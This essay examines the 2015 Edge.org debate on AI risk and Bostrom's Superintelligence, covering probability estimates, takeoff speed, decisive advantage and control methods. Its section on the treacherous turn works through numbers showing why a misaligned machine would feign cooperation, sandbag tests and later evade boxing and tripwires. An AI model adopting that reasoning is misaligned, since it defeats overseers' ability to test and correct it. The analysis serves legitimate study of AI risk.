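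Aguirre started from the only known case of technological intelligence, our own. Evolution produced it through millions of generations of creatures interacting in a rich environment, and he suspected that researchers would need nearly as much computation to match it. That would put AGI many decades away, even if computers kept improving exponentially and somebody knew how to use all that power. He estimated the chance of AGI at about 1 per cent within ten years and 10 per cent within thirty.

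The evolutionary argument alone would imply odds closer to zero. Aguirre explained that he had essentially multiplied the probability that his analysis was wrong by a probability more typical of AI experts:

P(AGI) ≈ P(Aguirre is wrong) × P(AGI according to experts).

He did not give either factor, but both can be roughly reconstructed. Toph's Notes, a reader's notes on the subject, gives the median answers from a survey of experts as a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2022 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. Those years fall a little before the ends of Aguirre's two periods, so his figures imply a 10 to 20 per cent chance that he was wrong. The experts' factor is also unreliable, since *How We're Predicting AI* found that expert forecasts contradicted one another and looked no different from those of non-experts.

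Aguirre was more confident that an early AGI would be "insane". Human minds are extremely complicated, but they are relatively stable because evolution has tested them for so long in difficult conditions. He expected researchers to assemble the first AGIs from separate parts for functions such as vision, language and reasoning. Many of these parts would be opaque, and he guessed that they would barely work together. In his view, "common sense" is partly a name for the stability people get from their evolutionary and social history, and a machine without that history would be unlikely to do just what its makers wanted.

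An unstable machine might just be bad at its job, and its developers would then fix it or give up on it. Aguirre allowed for this when he suggested that progress might stall near the human level. The dangerous case is a machine that is flawed but still works well enough to improve itself. He offered this as an intuition, and part of it is out of date because today's leading language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and pick up much of the common sense he expected early systems to lack. He was right that their inner workings would be hard to understand.

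### How sure is sure enough

Aguirre was frustrated by people who say they don't worry about one outcome because they expect another. He thought this reasonable when confidence is high and the unexpected outcome isn't very important. But when humanity's existence is at stake, he wrote, 75, 90 or even 99 per cent confidence is not enough.

The sum behind this is short, though Aguirre did not write it out. About 7.3 billion people were alive in 2015, so a 1 per cent chance of killing them all amounts to 73 million expected deaths. His 10 per cent, however, is only the chance that AGI arrives within thirty years. To get the chance of a catastrophe, one has to multiply it by the chance that AGI, once built, kills everyone. Aguirre gave no figure for that, so the second column here is only an illustration:

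| Chance of AGI within thirty years | Chance that it then kills everyone | Overall chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 365 million |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 73 million |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 7.3 million |

Aguirre drew a comparison with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN in Geneva. He wrote that physicists would never have built it if there had been a 1 per cent chance that it would make black holes that consumed the world, and that there were "extremely compelling arguments" against that happening.

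The main argument relies on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that produce collisions similar to the LHC's. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that over 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck Earth since it formed. They expected each of the collider's two major detectors to see about 10^17 collisions in total. Cosmic rays have therefore repeated the whole LHC programme about a hundred thousand times on Earth and a billion times on the Sun without destroying either.

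A cosmic ray strikes a target at rest, so any black hole it makes moves fast and might pass through the planet, whereas the LHC's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues expected any such black hole to decay almost at once. They argued that if charged black holes didn't decay, Earth and the Sun would already have stopped billions of them made by cosmic rays, with no visible effect. Even neutral ones would have stopped inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are much denser. They would have destroyed those stars long ago unless they grew too slowly to matter for billions of years, and astronomers can still see the stars.

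How far should anyone trust such a chain of reasoning? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report calculates the risk of a disaster as one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

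Ord and colleagues gave a real example from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* had found no reason to delay the collider. An influential analysis put the chance that it would make a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. That calculation took about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the reasoning. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, the estimated risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

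Several of the Edge physicists had worked on this kind of problem themselves. Wilczek co-wrote a 1982 paper on the collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, and Rees co-wrote the 1983 paper that first used cosmic rays to argue that accelerators could not trigger such a collapse.

The collider comparison supports Aguirre on one point. Cosmic rays have already produced collisions like the LHC's many times, but there has been no comparable natural test of AGI, so nobody has an equally strong argument that it is safe. Ord and colleagues' formula also applies to people who dismiss the danger. Suppose somebody is 95 per cent sure of an argument that AGI poses no risk, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the argument fails. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 per cent, or about 36 million expected deaths.

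The comparison is weaker as a guide to action. CERN could have left one machine switched off and lost some physics research. Many companies and countries can build AI, and doing without it would have serious drawbacks. Aguirre accepted this in 2015, when he wrote that AI would do "a multitude of great things" and that people neither could nor should try to stop its development generally. That position is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody would have built the LHC at a 1 per cent risk. His solution was to use the time before AGI arrived to "make our own" compelling reasons not to worry, if none already existed.

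### Does the arithmetic prove too much?

One can object that this reasoning would justify alarm at any imaginable disaster, since even an absurdly small probability gives a large expected loss if the stakes are large enough. Ord and colleagues considered a version of this objection in which their method would forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They replied that no plausible mechanism links dropping a pencil to disaster, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause one, and the expected losses cancel.

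Aguirre's simpler reply is that 1 to 10 per cent isn't tiny. People insure their houses against smaller risks. At 1 per cent, the expected number of deaths among the 7.3 billion people already alive would be 73 million. At one in a trillion, it would be less than 0.01, and one could reach an alarming total only by adding enormous numbers of future people.

That reply assumes that 1 per cent is a sensible estimate. Anyone can attach 1 per cent to an invented disaster and get the same 73 million expected deaths. AGI differs from the invented disaster in the quality of the reasons for expecting harm, such as Omohundro's argument about shutdown and Yudkowsky's about learned goals. The arithmetic shows how much those reasons matter if they are even moderately convincing, but not whether they are. It also doesn't show what to do about the risk. However high the stakes, a research programme would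 save lives only if it lowered the chance of extinction. Lowering it from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent would save 730,000 lives in expectation.

### What Tegmark, Rees and Wilczek wanted

Tegmark cited higher odds than Aguirre. He reported that most of the AI researchers at his institute's conference put the chance of human-level AI in their lifetime above 50 per cent. People who attend a conference on the future of AI are probably more inclined than their colleagues to expect human-level AI, so they are a poor sample of the field. But Tegmark needed to show only that it would be foolish to dismiss the possibility as science fiction.

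Max Tegmark argued that people control tigers because people are smarter, so they might lose control to something smarter still. He added that a machine could do harm without malice, just as people who build a hydroelectric dam have nothing against the ants whose anthill is in the way. He asked for research that combined computer science with the study of society, and compared it with the fire extinguishers and safety codes people developed after learning to make fire. In an interview with Pogue, *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, he compared AI to nuclear weapons in 1925, when they were only an idea and their danger would have been hard to explain.

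Tegmark's case depends on timing. In Massive Science's *Physicist Max Tegmark explains why AI will help humanity flourish*, he conceded that there is little point in thinking about superhuman AI today if it is hundreds of years away. He thought people who expected a long wait might well be right, but he considered it better to prepare a little too early than a little too late.

Rees considered a much longer timescale. He wrote that cautious people like himself expected the great changes to take centuries, but that even centuries are an instant compared with the billions of years ahead. He expected machines to do nearly all the thinking in the far future, because they can work in space and computers don't have the chemical and metabolic limits of organic brains. His worries about the nearer term included a "hyper computer" that gives its owner dominance over international finance. The only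 response he asked for was guidelines on responsible innovation. He was modest about his own predictions, and Rees (2015) called scientists "rotten forecasters" a few months later in *How soon will robots take over the world?*

Wilczek took from Hume the idea that passions rule reason, and concluded that incentives drive the behaviour of machines as well as people. He focused on military AI because armies have vast resources, invest heavily in AI research and feel compelled to compete with one another. The danger he described doesn't require AGI, since a drone can be aggressive without being good at anything else. Aguirre's method of putting the problem off until researchers have thought about it doesn't suit this danger, because the competition had already begun. Wilczek asked researchers for restraint. He didn't treat the prospect of machines overtaking people in general as urgent, and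 in a later Edge talk, *Ecology of Intelligence*, he expected it to take decades or even centuries.

### The end of humanity by statistics

Bousso reached a gloomy forecast without considering how any machine works. He assumed that we are typical of all the intelligent beings, human or artificial, who ever live on Earth. A randomly chosen member of any group has a 0.1 per cent chance of being among its first 0.1 per cent. He admitted that our ancestors of ten thousand years ago would have lost a bet that they were typical, but 99.9 per cent of all the people who ever live would win it.

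Rough figures show how this leads to a limit of about a million years. Suppose that 100 billion people have been born and that 130 million more are born each year. If that continues for a million years, another 130 trillion people will be born, and everyone alive today will have been among the first 0.08 per cent of all people. Bousso concluded that humanity is unlikely to last many millions of years. For the same reason, he thought it unlikely that a much larger or longer-lived civilization of thinking machines would replace us, because we would then be unusually early in the combined series of humans and machines. His argument conflicts with Rees's account, in which machine culture lasts for billions of years. It also counts against any AI catastrophe in which the victorious machines become a vast population of thinkers.

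The argument is older than Bousso's essay, and he credited the astrophysicists J. R. Gott and Alexander Vilenkin among others. In Preposterous Universe's *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, the host thought it "a little bit presumptuous" to work out a civilization's lifetime by reasoning alone.

The argument's main weakness is its assumption that we are a random draw. Bousso defended this assumption with the example of a hydrogen atom. Physicists who find an electron don't seriously suppose that it belongs to an atom a mile away, because quantum theory makes that extremely improbable. That probability comes from a tested theory, but no theory describes a process that picked us from all the people who will ever live, most of whom may not exist yet.

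The result also changes under another assumption that is no easier to refute. Suppose humanity will total either 200 billion or 200 trillion people, and the two totals seem equally likely at first. If we are a random draw, finding ourselves among the first 200 billion favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. But one could also assume that the larger total gives us 1,000 times as many chances to exist. That favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1, and the two effects cancel. Bousso's forecast therefore adds little to the case for AI risk, even though it sounds more alarming than Aguirre's.

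### Two stories against waiting

Russell and Yudkowsky both argued that a distant date is no reason to relax. In his response on Edge, Russell reminded people who saw no conceivable risk for centuries that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had confidently denied that anyone would ever extract atomic energy. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilárd invented the neutron-induced chain reaction.

The history mostly supports him. Rutherford spoke in Leicester on 11 September 1933 and called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine", though press reports leave some doubt about whether he meant it was impossible or only impossible with the methods of the time. Szilárd, who was living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and later recalled that the idea of the chain reaction came to him as he crossed a street. Historians often date this to 12 September, but Szilárd's recollection doesn't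 fix the day, so the 24-hour gap is plausible but not certain. He also had only an idea and did not know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin did not split uranium until December 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942.

Nine years from "moonshine" to a working reactor is still very fast, and enough for Russell's story to show that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is possible. The story can't show how often this happens, because Russell chose it for its outcome, and people rarely tell stories about confident denials that turned out to be correct. The AI forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI* also erred in the other direction, since people kept predicting that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

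Yudkowsky, crediting the example to Russell, wrote that if an advanced alien civilization radioed that it would arrive in sixty years, people would not shrug and say that sixty years is a long time, "especially not if you had children." The example distinguishes when an event will happen from how much it matters, two things that many discussions of AI confuse. But it makes the case look stronger than it is, because the aliens are certain to come and have told us when. If they had only a 10 per cent chance of arriving, people would presumably still prepare, but they would argue about how much to spend.

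Neither story shows that early work will be useful. People who knew only that aliens were coming might not know what to prepare for. Yudkowsky argued for starting before anyone could test a solution, citing the stakes and his belief that some of the problems were already foreseeable.

### Physicists who were not worried

Physicists disagreed about when general AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Mather (2015), in *It's Going To Be A Wild Ride*, expected it "fairly soon" because it violates no known law of nature and the world was investing trillions of dollars in electronics. Gershenfeld (2015), in *Yes, But*, thought the debate over whether AI would bring salvation or damnation would soon be irrelevant. He argued that people notice an exponential technology only when it seems to explode, which is about when limits on its growth usually set in.

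Freeman Dyson wrote in a three-sentence answer that he did not believe thinking machines existed or were likely to exist in the foreseeable future. If he was right, the question was irrelevant, and if he was wrong, "as I often am", his thoughts about it were irrelevant. He declined the question gracefully, but his answer is close to the attitude that frustrated Aguirre. Someone who is often wrong has a reason to consider what would follow if he were wrong this time.

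Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, estimated that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts of power using 2015 technology, while a brain uses about 10 watts. Matching the brain would require a million million-fold gain in efficiency, or about 40 doublings. At three years per doubling, that would take about 120 years.

But a dangerous machine need not be as efficient as a brain. If its owners supplied 10 megawatts, about 20 doublings would be enough, and the wait would fall to 60 years. The calculation also assumes that a machine needs the brain's full storage and processing capacity to compete with it. Ord and colleagues had flaws like these in mind, and either could shorten the wait by decades.

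Besides arguing from dates, Krauss pictured intelligent machines as helpful partners and wrote that people can end a partnership when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Omohundro would question whether the machine would let them end it. Krauss was also more hopeful than Wilczek about military systems. He found it worrying to imagine machines in control of nuclear weapons, but thought that with enough redundancy and safeguards they would not necessarily make worse decisions than people do.

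Garrett Lisi, another theoretical physicist, called his essay "I, for one, welcome our machine overlords". According to Unearned Wisdom's summary, *Antony Garrett Lisi (What to think about machines that think)*, he expected sentient machines to compete for resources without necessarily harming people, and compared them to corporations, which already act autonomously within the law. Hillis made the same comparison but found it more worrying. They disagree about how well the law restrains corporations today and whether it would still restrain something much more capable.

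### Aguirre's odds ten years later

Aguirre's ten-year period ended in January 2025, and most people would say that AGI had not arrived. He expected this, but one outcome does little to confirm his 1 per cent estimate, because AGI would probably not have arrived even if the chance had been 30 per cent. His thirty-year period runs until 2045, but he later came to expect AGI much sooner than his 10 per cent estimate implies.

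By 2025 Aguirre was executive director of the Future of Life Institute. The institute's podcast introduced his essay *Keep the Future Human* with the claim that AI companies were likely to reach AGI soon, "possibly within years". In the essay, Aguirre (2025) called for closing the "gates" to autonomous, general-purpose AI that is smarter than people, and for building powerful and trustworthy tools instead. According to a summary of the essay, he proposed hard limits on computing power, stricter liability and comprehensive safety standards. He wanted governments to set the limits, as they have for nuclear technology and the bioengineering of humans.

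Aguirre did not reverse himself completely. In 2015 he had opposed stopping AI "generally", and Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* still calls for building many other forms of it. His view changed more on what people are able to stop. In 2015 he had hoped only that researchers would make AGI safer as they developed it, but in the closing chapter he rejected the idea that AGI is inevitable. The earlier hope was easier to hold when he thought they probably had more than thirty years. With perhaps only a few years left and no argument for safety as strong as the one from cosmic rays, he now treated AGI as he had said physicists would treat a collider with a 1 per cent chance of destroying the world.

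## What the books argued that the essays left out

Aguirre gave odds for the arrival of AGI but not for what it would do afterwards. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the fullest attempt of those years to explain why it might do something terrible. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, noted in his review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), that Bostrom commits himself to neither a date nor a probability. But the book's tone suggested to Davis that Bostrom put the danger at one half or more.

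The early chapters survey the routes to greater-than-human intelligence, including AI, genetic changes to humans, links between brains and computers, and large networks. The middle chapters argue that a human-level machine may improve very quickly, that one project may end up in control of the world, and that its machine will probably have goals that are bad for people. The rest of the book is mostly about how to prevent this.

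The table compares these later chapters with six of the Edge essays. "Argues" means the contributor gives a reason or a worked example, and "asserts" means he states the step without either. The table leaves out Tallinn because he wrote mainly about scientists' duty to check for disasters.

| Step in the book | Russell | Omohundro | Yudkowsky | Tegmark | Aguirre | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
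| Fast takeoff from the human level | omits | asserts | omits | asks whether | asserts, with a doubt | asserts |
| One system gains a decisive advantage | omits | omits | asserts | omits | omits | omits |
| Goals are independent of intelligence | argues | asserts | argues | asserts | omits | omits |
| Instrumental subgoals | omits | asserts | omits | omits | omits | omits |
| Good behaviour while weak | omits | omits | argues | omits | omits | omits |
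| Perverse fulfilment of goals | argues | omits | argues | omits | asserts | omits |
| Methods of control from outside | omits | argues | omits | omits | omits | asserts the need |
| Value loading | argues | asserts | argues | omits | omits | asserts the need |

Yudkowsky argues four of the eight steps, more than anyone else. None of the six argues for a fast takeoff, a decisive advantage or instrumental subgoals, which are the steps that explain how a machine would become powerful. The essays are much better on what goals a machine might have. Omohundro had defended his list of subgoals in earlier papers, but the collection has little on why people couldn't defeat a badly designed machine besides Tegmark's remark that people control tigers by being smarter.

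### How fast a machine might improve

Bostrom used "takeoff" for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, and described its speed with one relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. As the system gets better at AI research, it supplies more of the effort itself. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system begins to supply most of the effort. From then on, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next one.

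Suppose that a system's ability starts at 1 and initially rises at a rate of 1 a year. How long it takes to double, and double again, depends on what happens to the two quantities:

| Effort and recalcitrance | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People supply constant effort; recalcitrance is constant | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| The machine's effort equals its ability; recalcitrance is constant | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
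| The same machine; recalcitrance halves whenever ability doubles | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| The same machine; recalcitrance quadruples whenever ability doubles | 18 months | 72 months | 288 months |

In the third row, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so ability would become infinite after exactly a year. One of Bostrom's illustrations reaches infinity after 18 months, but he didn't believe any real system could follow such a curve to the end. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to Davis's review, quotes Bostrom's warning that recalcitrance would change as the system neared the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". In the fourth row, a machine improves itself but still progresses more slowly than the people in the first row, because each gain makes the next one so much harder.

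Anyone arguing for a fast takeoff therefore has to argue that recalcitrance will be low near the human level. Bostrom gave several reasons why it might be. A machine that learns to read as well as a person could soon absorb whole libraries. If its software works, its owners can buy more computers to run it on. One missing idea may also be holding back an otherwise very good design, so that the machine improves suddenly once somebody finds that idea. He counted a takeoff as fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely.

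Two of the Edge essays can be restated in these terms. Aguirre suggested that progress might stall until somebody finds a mentally stable design, which would mean that recalcitrance is high just where Bostrom expected it to be low. Dietterich argued that each generation of machines needs new discoveries, which is a reason to expect recalcitrance to rise unless the discoveries keep coming. Neither writer had the space to say how large the effect would be. Bostrom's relation shows what people disagree about, but it can't be used to estimate the effect or settle the disagreement because nobody has measured recalcitrance.

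### From speed to power

Bostrom wrote that a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for it to take complete control of the world. It might then form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Whether the leading project gains this advantage depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the project's head start over its nearest rival. A project six months ahead would finish a one-week takeoff before its rival began, while many projects would go through a thirty-year takeoff together.

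Suppose two projects follow the same path in the growth table, six months apart. In the first row, where people do the work, the leader has an ability of 4 after three years and its rival 3.5, so the lead hardly matters. In the second row, the leader is always about 1.65 times as able as its rival. In the third, the leader reaches 12 after eleven months, while the rival is still at 1.7. The leader is then seven times as able, and the ratio keeps rising.

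A machine's ability doesn't by itself give it power over anything. Bostrom argued that a machine could gain power through what he called cognitive superpowers, skills at which it might far outdo people. MIRI lists strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity among them. A machine with no body could use such skills to earn money, persuade people to act for it and design equipment for them to build.

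He also considered why people with a large advantage often fail to press it. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, but it did not conquer the world. Bostrom suggested that human leaders are cautious about gambling what they have, get less satisfaction from each further gain, and must persuade many other people to go along with them. A machine might have none of these restraints. This is a reasonable point about a pure maximizer, but it depends on the machine's utility function. A machine designed to be averse to risk, as Russell wanted, would have at least the first restraint, caution.

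Omohundro's essay instead described arms races among many military and financial systems that try to outdo each other. Bostrom's book has a chapter on outcomes with many competing powers, but several of his most frightening scenarios need a single winner. The essays that leave out this assumption are in some ways easier to defend, since a person can worry about a badly chosen utility function without believing that one machine will rule the world.

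### The treacherous turn

Yudkowsky's smiley-face machine behaves well at first because it can't yet do anything worse. Bostrom added a machine that behaves well deliberately, because it understands that its makers will change it or switch it off if they learn its real goal. It cooperates while it is weak and acts on that goal once they can no longer stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.

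An example with invented numbers shows why such a machine would wait. Suppose achieving its goal is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. If it rebels today, it has a 1 per cent chance of success, so rebellion is worth 0.01. If it cooperates, it has a 90 per cent chance of being released with its goal unchanged, and then a 50 per cent chance of success. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or 45 times as much as rebellion. To behave this way, the machine needs only a goal that extends beyond the test and a fair idea of its situation, not an instinct for deceit.

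The difference matters for testing. Developers might expose the smiley-face machine by running it in a simulated world where it has nanotechnology. A machine that expects to be tested might recognize the simulation and help everybody in it. Bostrom also pointed out that such a machine might deliberately fail some tests to hide how capable it had become. He imagined a long period in which self-driving cars and military drones cause accidents because they aren't clever enough, and each improvement makes them safer. People would then have good evidence that smarter machines are safer, and they would wrongly apply that conclusion to the first machine that was an exception.

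Developers can also gain the advantage by retraining the machine often. If it has only a 1 per cent chance of keeping its goal until release, waiting is worth 0.005 and rebelling at once is worth 0.01, so it does better to rebel while people can still stop it. Bostrom's story also requires the machine to become good at deception before its makers notice that it has started to deceive. If the skill develops gradually, they will probably see clumsy attempts first. Bostrom could reply that developers who train away the attempts they notice may be left with the ones they miss. Their response to the early attempts therefore matters, but the turn need not come without warning.

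### Two kinds of control

Bostrom called methods that limit what a machine can do capability control, and methods that shape what it wants motivation selection.

Capability control includes keeping the machine in a sealed environment, limiting its intelligence or information, and setting tripwires that shut it down if it does something forbidden. It also includes incentives, such as surrounding the machine with other agents that reward cooperation and punish harm. Omohundro's secure infrastructure and legal incentives are forms of capability control, as are Dietterich's limits on resources. In a stranger example from the book, a machine might behave well because it suspects that it lives in a simulation whose makers will punish it for misbehaving. Davis saw this as the belief in a God who punishes sin, restated for modern philosophers, and thought it faced the same traditional objection,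 that the evidence for the punishment is weak.

The most direct method of motivation selection is to write the machine's rules or goal by hand. Designers can also give the machine modest goals, such as only answering questions. They can start from a mind that already has decent motives, such as a human one, and make it more intelligent. Or they can describe a way to work out the right values and leave the machine to follow it, which Bostrom called indirect normativity. Russell's proposal is close to this last method, because his machine learns from people what they value.

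Bostrom regarded capability control, which limits what a machine can do, as mostly temporary. A machine in a sealed box is of little use, and people who consult it give it a way to influence the world. He wanted the limits to hold long enough to get the machine's motives right. Omohundro and Dietterich relied much more on limits, and neither explained what would happen when the owners of a useful machine wanted to remove those limits.

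Getting the motives right is hard partly because a machine may satisfy the words of a goal in a way its makers never intended, which Bostrom called perverse instantiation. He also described machines that do what their makers asked but ruin the world through excess effort. Davis retells the case of a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips, which makes them and then exhausts the resources of the universe checking its count. If one count leaves a one in a thousand chance of error and a second leaves one in a million, the second raises the expected utility from 0.999 to 0.999999, and a machine that has no other goal will carry it out. Limiting the score would stop the smiley-face machine from covering the universe with faces, but it would not stop this machine, which can always become slightly more certain that it has reached the limit. Even a small penalty for using resources would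 keep it from checking indefinitely.

Value loading is also hard to time, because a young machine may be unable to understand human values and a superintelligent one may resist having them installed. *Superintelligence 20*, a post from an online reading group on the book, suggests that designers can't just build a machine clever enough to understand human values before turning it on, because the machine probably has to learn about the world by interacting with it and will need some motives while it does so. GPT-4's ability to judge what people want makes this dilemma less severe.

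### Bostrom's own essay

Bostrom had the best material of any contributor for explaining these steps, but he used almost none of it in his Edge essay. He first complained that people form opinions on the subject too quickly and that many senior intellectuals don't know the recent work. He then made four numbered claims. The first is that machines will probably become better at thinking than people, just as they are already stronger and faster than any animal. The second is that there is little information about when this will happen, so the estimate should be broad. The third is that the step to superintelligence will probably be quicker than the step to the human level. The fourth is that superintelligence could be the best or the worst thing in human history, "for reasons that I have described elsewhere."

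The first two claims come with brief reasons and the third with none. The fourth matters most because it makes the subject urgent, but readers have to go to the book for the reasons behind it. Bostrom added that the chance of a good outcome depends mainly on how hard the problem is, and that human effort will have "some effect on the odds". Even a small effect matters a great deal if the stakes are as high as he believed. But he was asking readers who hadn't read *Superintelligence* to support a solution without explaining the problem to them.

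His argument for acting early is better. Money spent now would begin the work and bring talented mathematicians, computer scientists and perhaps philosophers into the field, so that they would be in place when the nature of the challenge became clearer. The argument holds even if much of the early research turns out to be useless. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said he wanted the book to draw attention to the risk and to make enough progress that people could see specific research projects to pursue. The essay's request for talent and money serves the second aim.

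### Two shorter books

Two popular books had already presented much of the case. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, based *Our Final Invention* (2013) on interviews with people in the field, including Omohundro. The book opens with a machine called the Busy Child, which passes the human level of intelligence, keeps improving, and finds that its makers have disconnected it from the internet. Barrat gave readers the steps in the argument about power that the Edge essays lack, but he relied on a story and expert opinion, while Bostrom offered an argument about recalcitrance.

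MIRI published *Smarter Than Us* (2014), a very short book by Stuart Armstrong for readers with no technical background. Armstrong, who later worked with Mindermann on the limits of learning human values, argued that people dominate the planet through intelligence, not strength, and that it would be extremely difficult to tell a powerful computer exactly what people want. The book is closer to the Edge essays than to *Superintelligence* because it is mostly about goals. That a book had this same emphasis suggests that the essays' omissions weren't only a matter of length. The argument about goals is easier to make briefly because an example such as the paper clips explains it in a few sentences, whereas a fast takeoff has no equally familiar example.

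### What Russell gained by being brief

Russell turned the lack of space into an advantage. His Edge response leaves out the singleton, the takeoff and the treacherous turn, and relies on the utility function, expected utility and inverse reinforcement learning. AI researchers already had these concepts in their textbooks, including the one Russell wrote with Norvig. He began with what everyone in the field was trying to do and showed that they had left out half of it. A researcher could accept this argument without believing anything unusual about the future.

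Russell's commercial argument for value alignment, based on household robots and self-driving cars, also did not depend on superintelligence. If Bostrom is wrong about takeoff, much of *Superintelligence* loses its urgency, but Russell's programme is still worth funding. He proposed that AI research should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and remarked that this would turn moral philosophy into a key industry.

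The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford, quotes an earlier comment on Edge in which Russell made the argument even more briefly. He said that the primary concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions, and he gave two reasons. The utility function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and any sufficiently capable system will try to keep running and acquire resources to succeed at its task. Russell's 2015 essay omits the second point, and the earlier comment is probably the best short statement of the argument by any of the contributors.

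Some assumptions are easy to miss in the essays. Russell wrote that misaligned values could lead to species-ending problems "if the machines are more capable than humans". That clause assumes nearly everything Bostrom tried to establish in his chapters on takeoff and decisive advantage. A machine can be more capable than any one person and still less capable than all people working together with their own machines. Russell's essay makes a strong case for alignment research, but it doesn't explain why misalignment would end in extinction.

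### Whether length persuaded

Brundage's *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* noted that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but added that misdescriptions of his ideas were common. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) said that some participants in that late-2014 conversation "probably haven't had time to read" the book. *Machine Smart*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praised the 352-page book as thorough and summed up its conclusion in one sentence, that we had better be very careful what kind of intelligent machines we build.

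*When I Say "Bruno Latour" I Don't Mean "Banana Till"* (Naughton, 2015) shows how little of a long argument a sympathetic reader may retain. John Naughton, a Cambridge academic and newspaper columnist, badly wanted a personal assistant that could discuss political philosophy as well as a graduate student and invent plausible excuses for him. But his dictation software had just turned the name of the French sociologist Bruno Latour into "Banana till". He asked himself whether thinking machines should bother him and answered "Probably". He then quoted Bostrom's image of a train that may not stop or even slow down at Humanville Station, and ended by agreeing that he should be careful what he wished for.

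Naughton's response is closer to agreement than to doubt, but he took the book's picture of a fast takeoff without any of its reasons for expecting one, and he asked for no research. Norvig took the idea of a mind that thinks like a person but a thousand times faster from the same part of the book. In the passage that MIRI reprinted, he used it to argue that more intelligence doesn't help with some problems. Two readers are too few to measure the book's effect, but both reacted to the claim that machines would quickly surpass people, which the risk-concerned essays had left almost undefended.

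Davis reviewed Bostrom's book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in March 2015. He called the first three chapters the best survey of their subject he had seen, but rejected most of the rest. He respected the length of Bostrom's argument, which also gave him more to criticize.

Davis first objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity. Bostrom had drawn on Yudkowsky's remark that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a man and a mouse, and inferred that a machine would cross the smaller gap quickly. Davis replied that science knows less about what made Einstein exceptional than about what all people share, so the step from ordinary person to Einstein could be the slow one. MIRI answered that Bostrom used the single number only as a simplification. He had written that if we learned an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea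 what it could do. The argument needs only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and that also improves other useful abilities. This version of the claim is better, but it leaves open whether the other abilities would keep up.

Davis also thought that speed was overrated, because a slower machine can do everything that one ten times as fast can do if it has ten times as long. MIRI replied that speed is dangerous because it saves time. AI scientists that think a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. The figures are right, but science also takes physical work, and MIRI conceded in a note that some discoveries first require building a particle accelerator. Suppose a project takes a year, and a tenth of that goes on construction and experiments that nobody can hurry. Thinking a million times faster would then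 shorten the project only to about five weeks. That tenfold gain would still give a government or a company a large advantage, but it is far less than centuries of progress in a few days.

Both sides used animals to argue about whether intelligence brings power. Davis asked why a superintelligence should relate to people as people relate to mice, rather than as elephants relate to mice. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule them. MIRI answered that engineers can do things that evolution can't easily do, such as copying a mind or speeding it up. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a talk by a critic who first sets out the case fairly, makes the same point with a cheetah, which might seem to be the fastest possible thing to anyone who had never seen a motorcycle. This weakens Davis's comparison, but it doesn't show that a machine much better than animals at thinking could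 defeat eight billion people who objected. MIRI protested that Bostrom had never claimed a superintelligence would be omnipotent, only that it would have an advantage like the one people have over chimpanzees. But chimpanzees, unlike people, can't read plans or build machines of their own.

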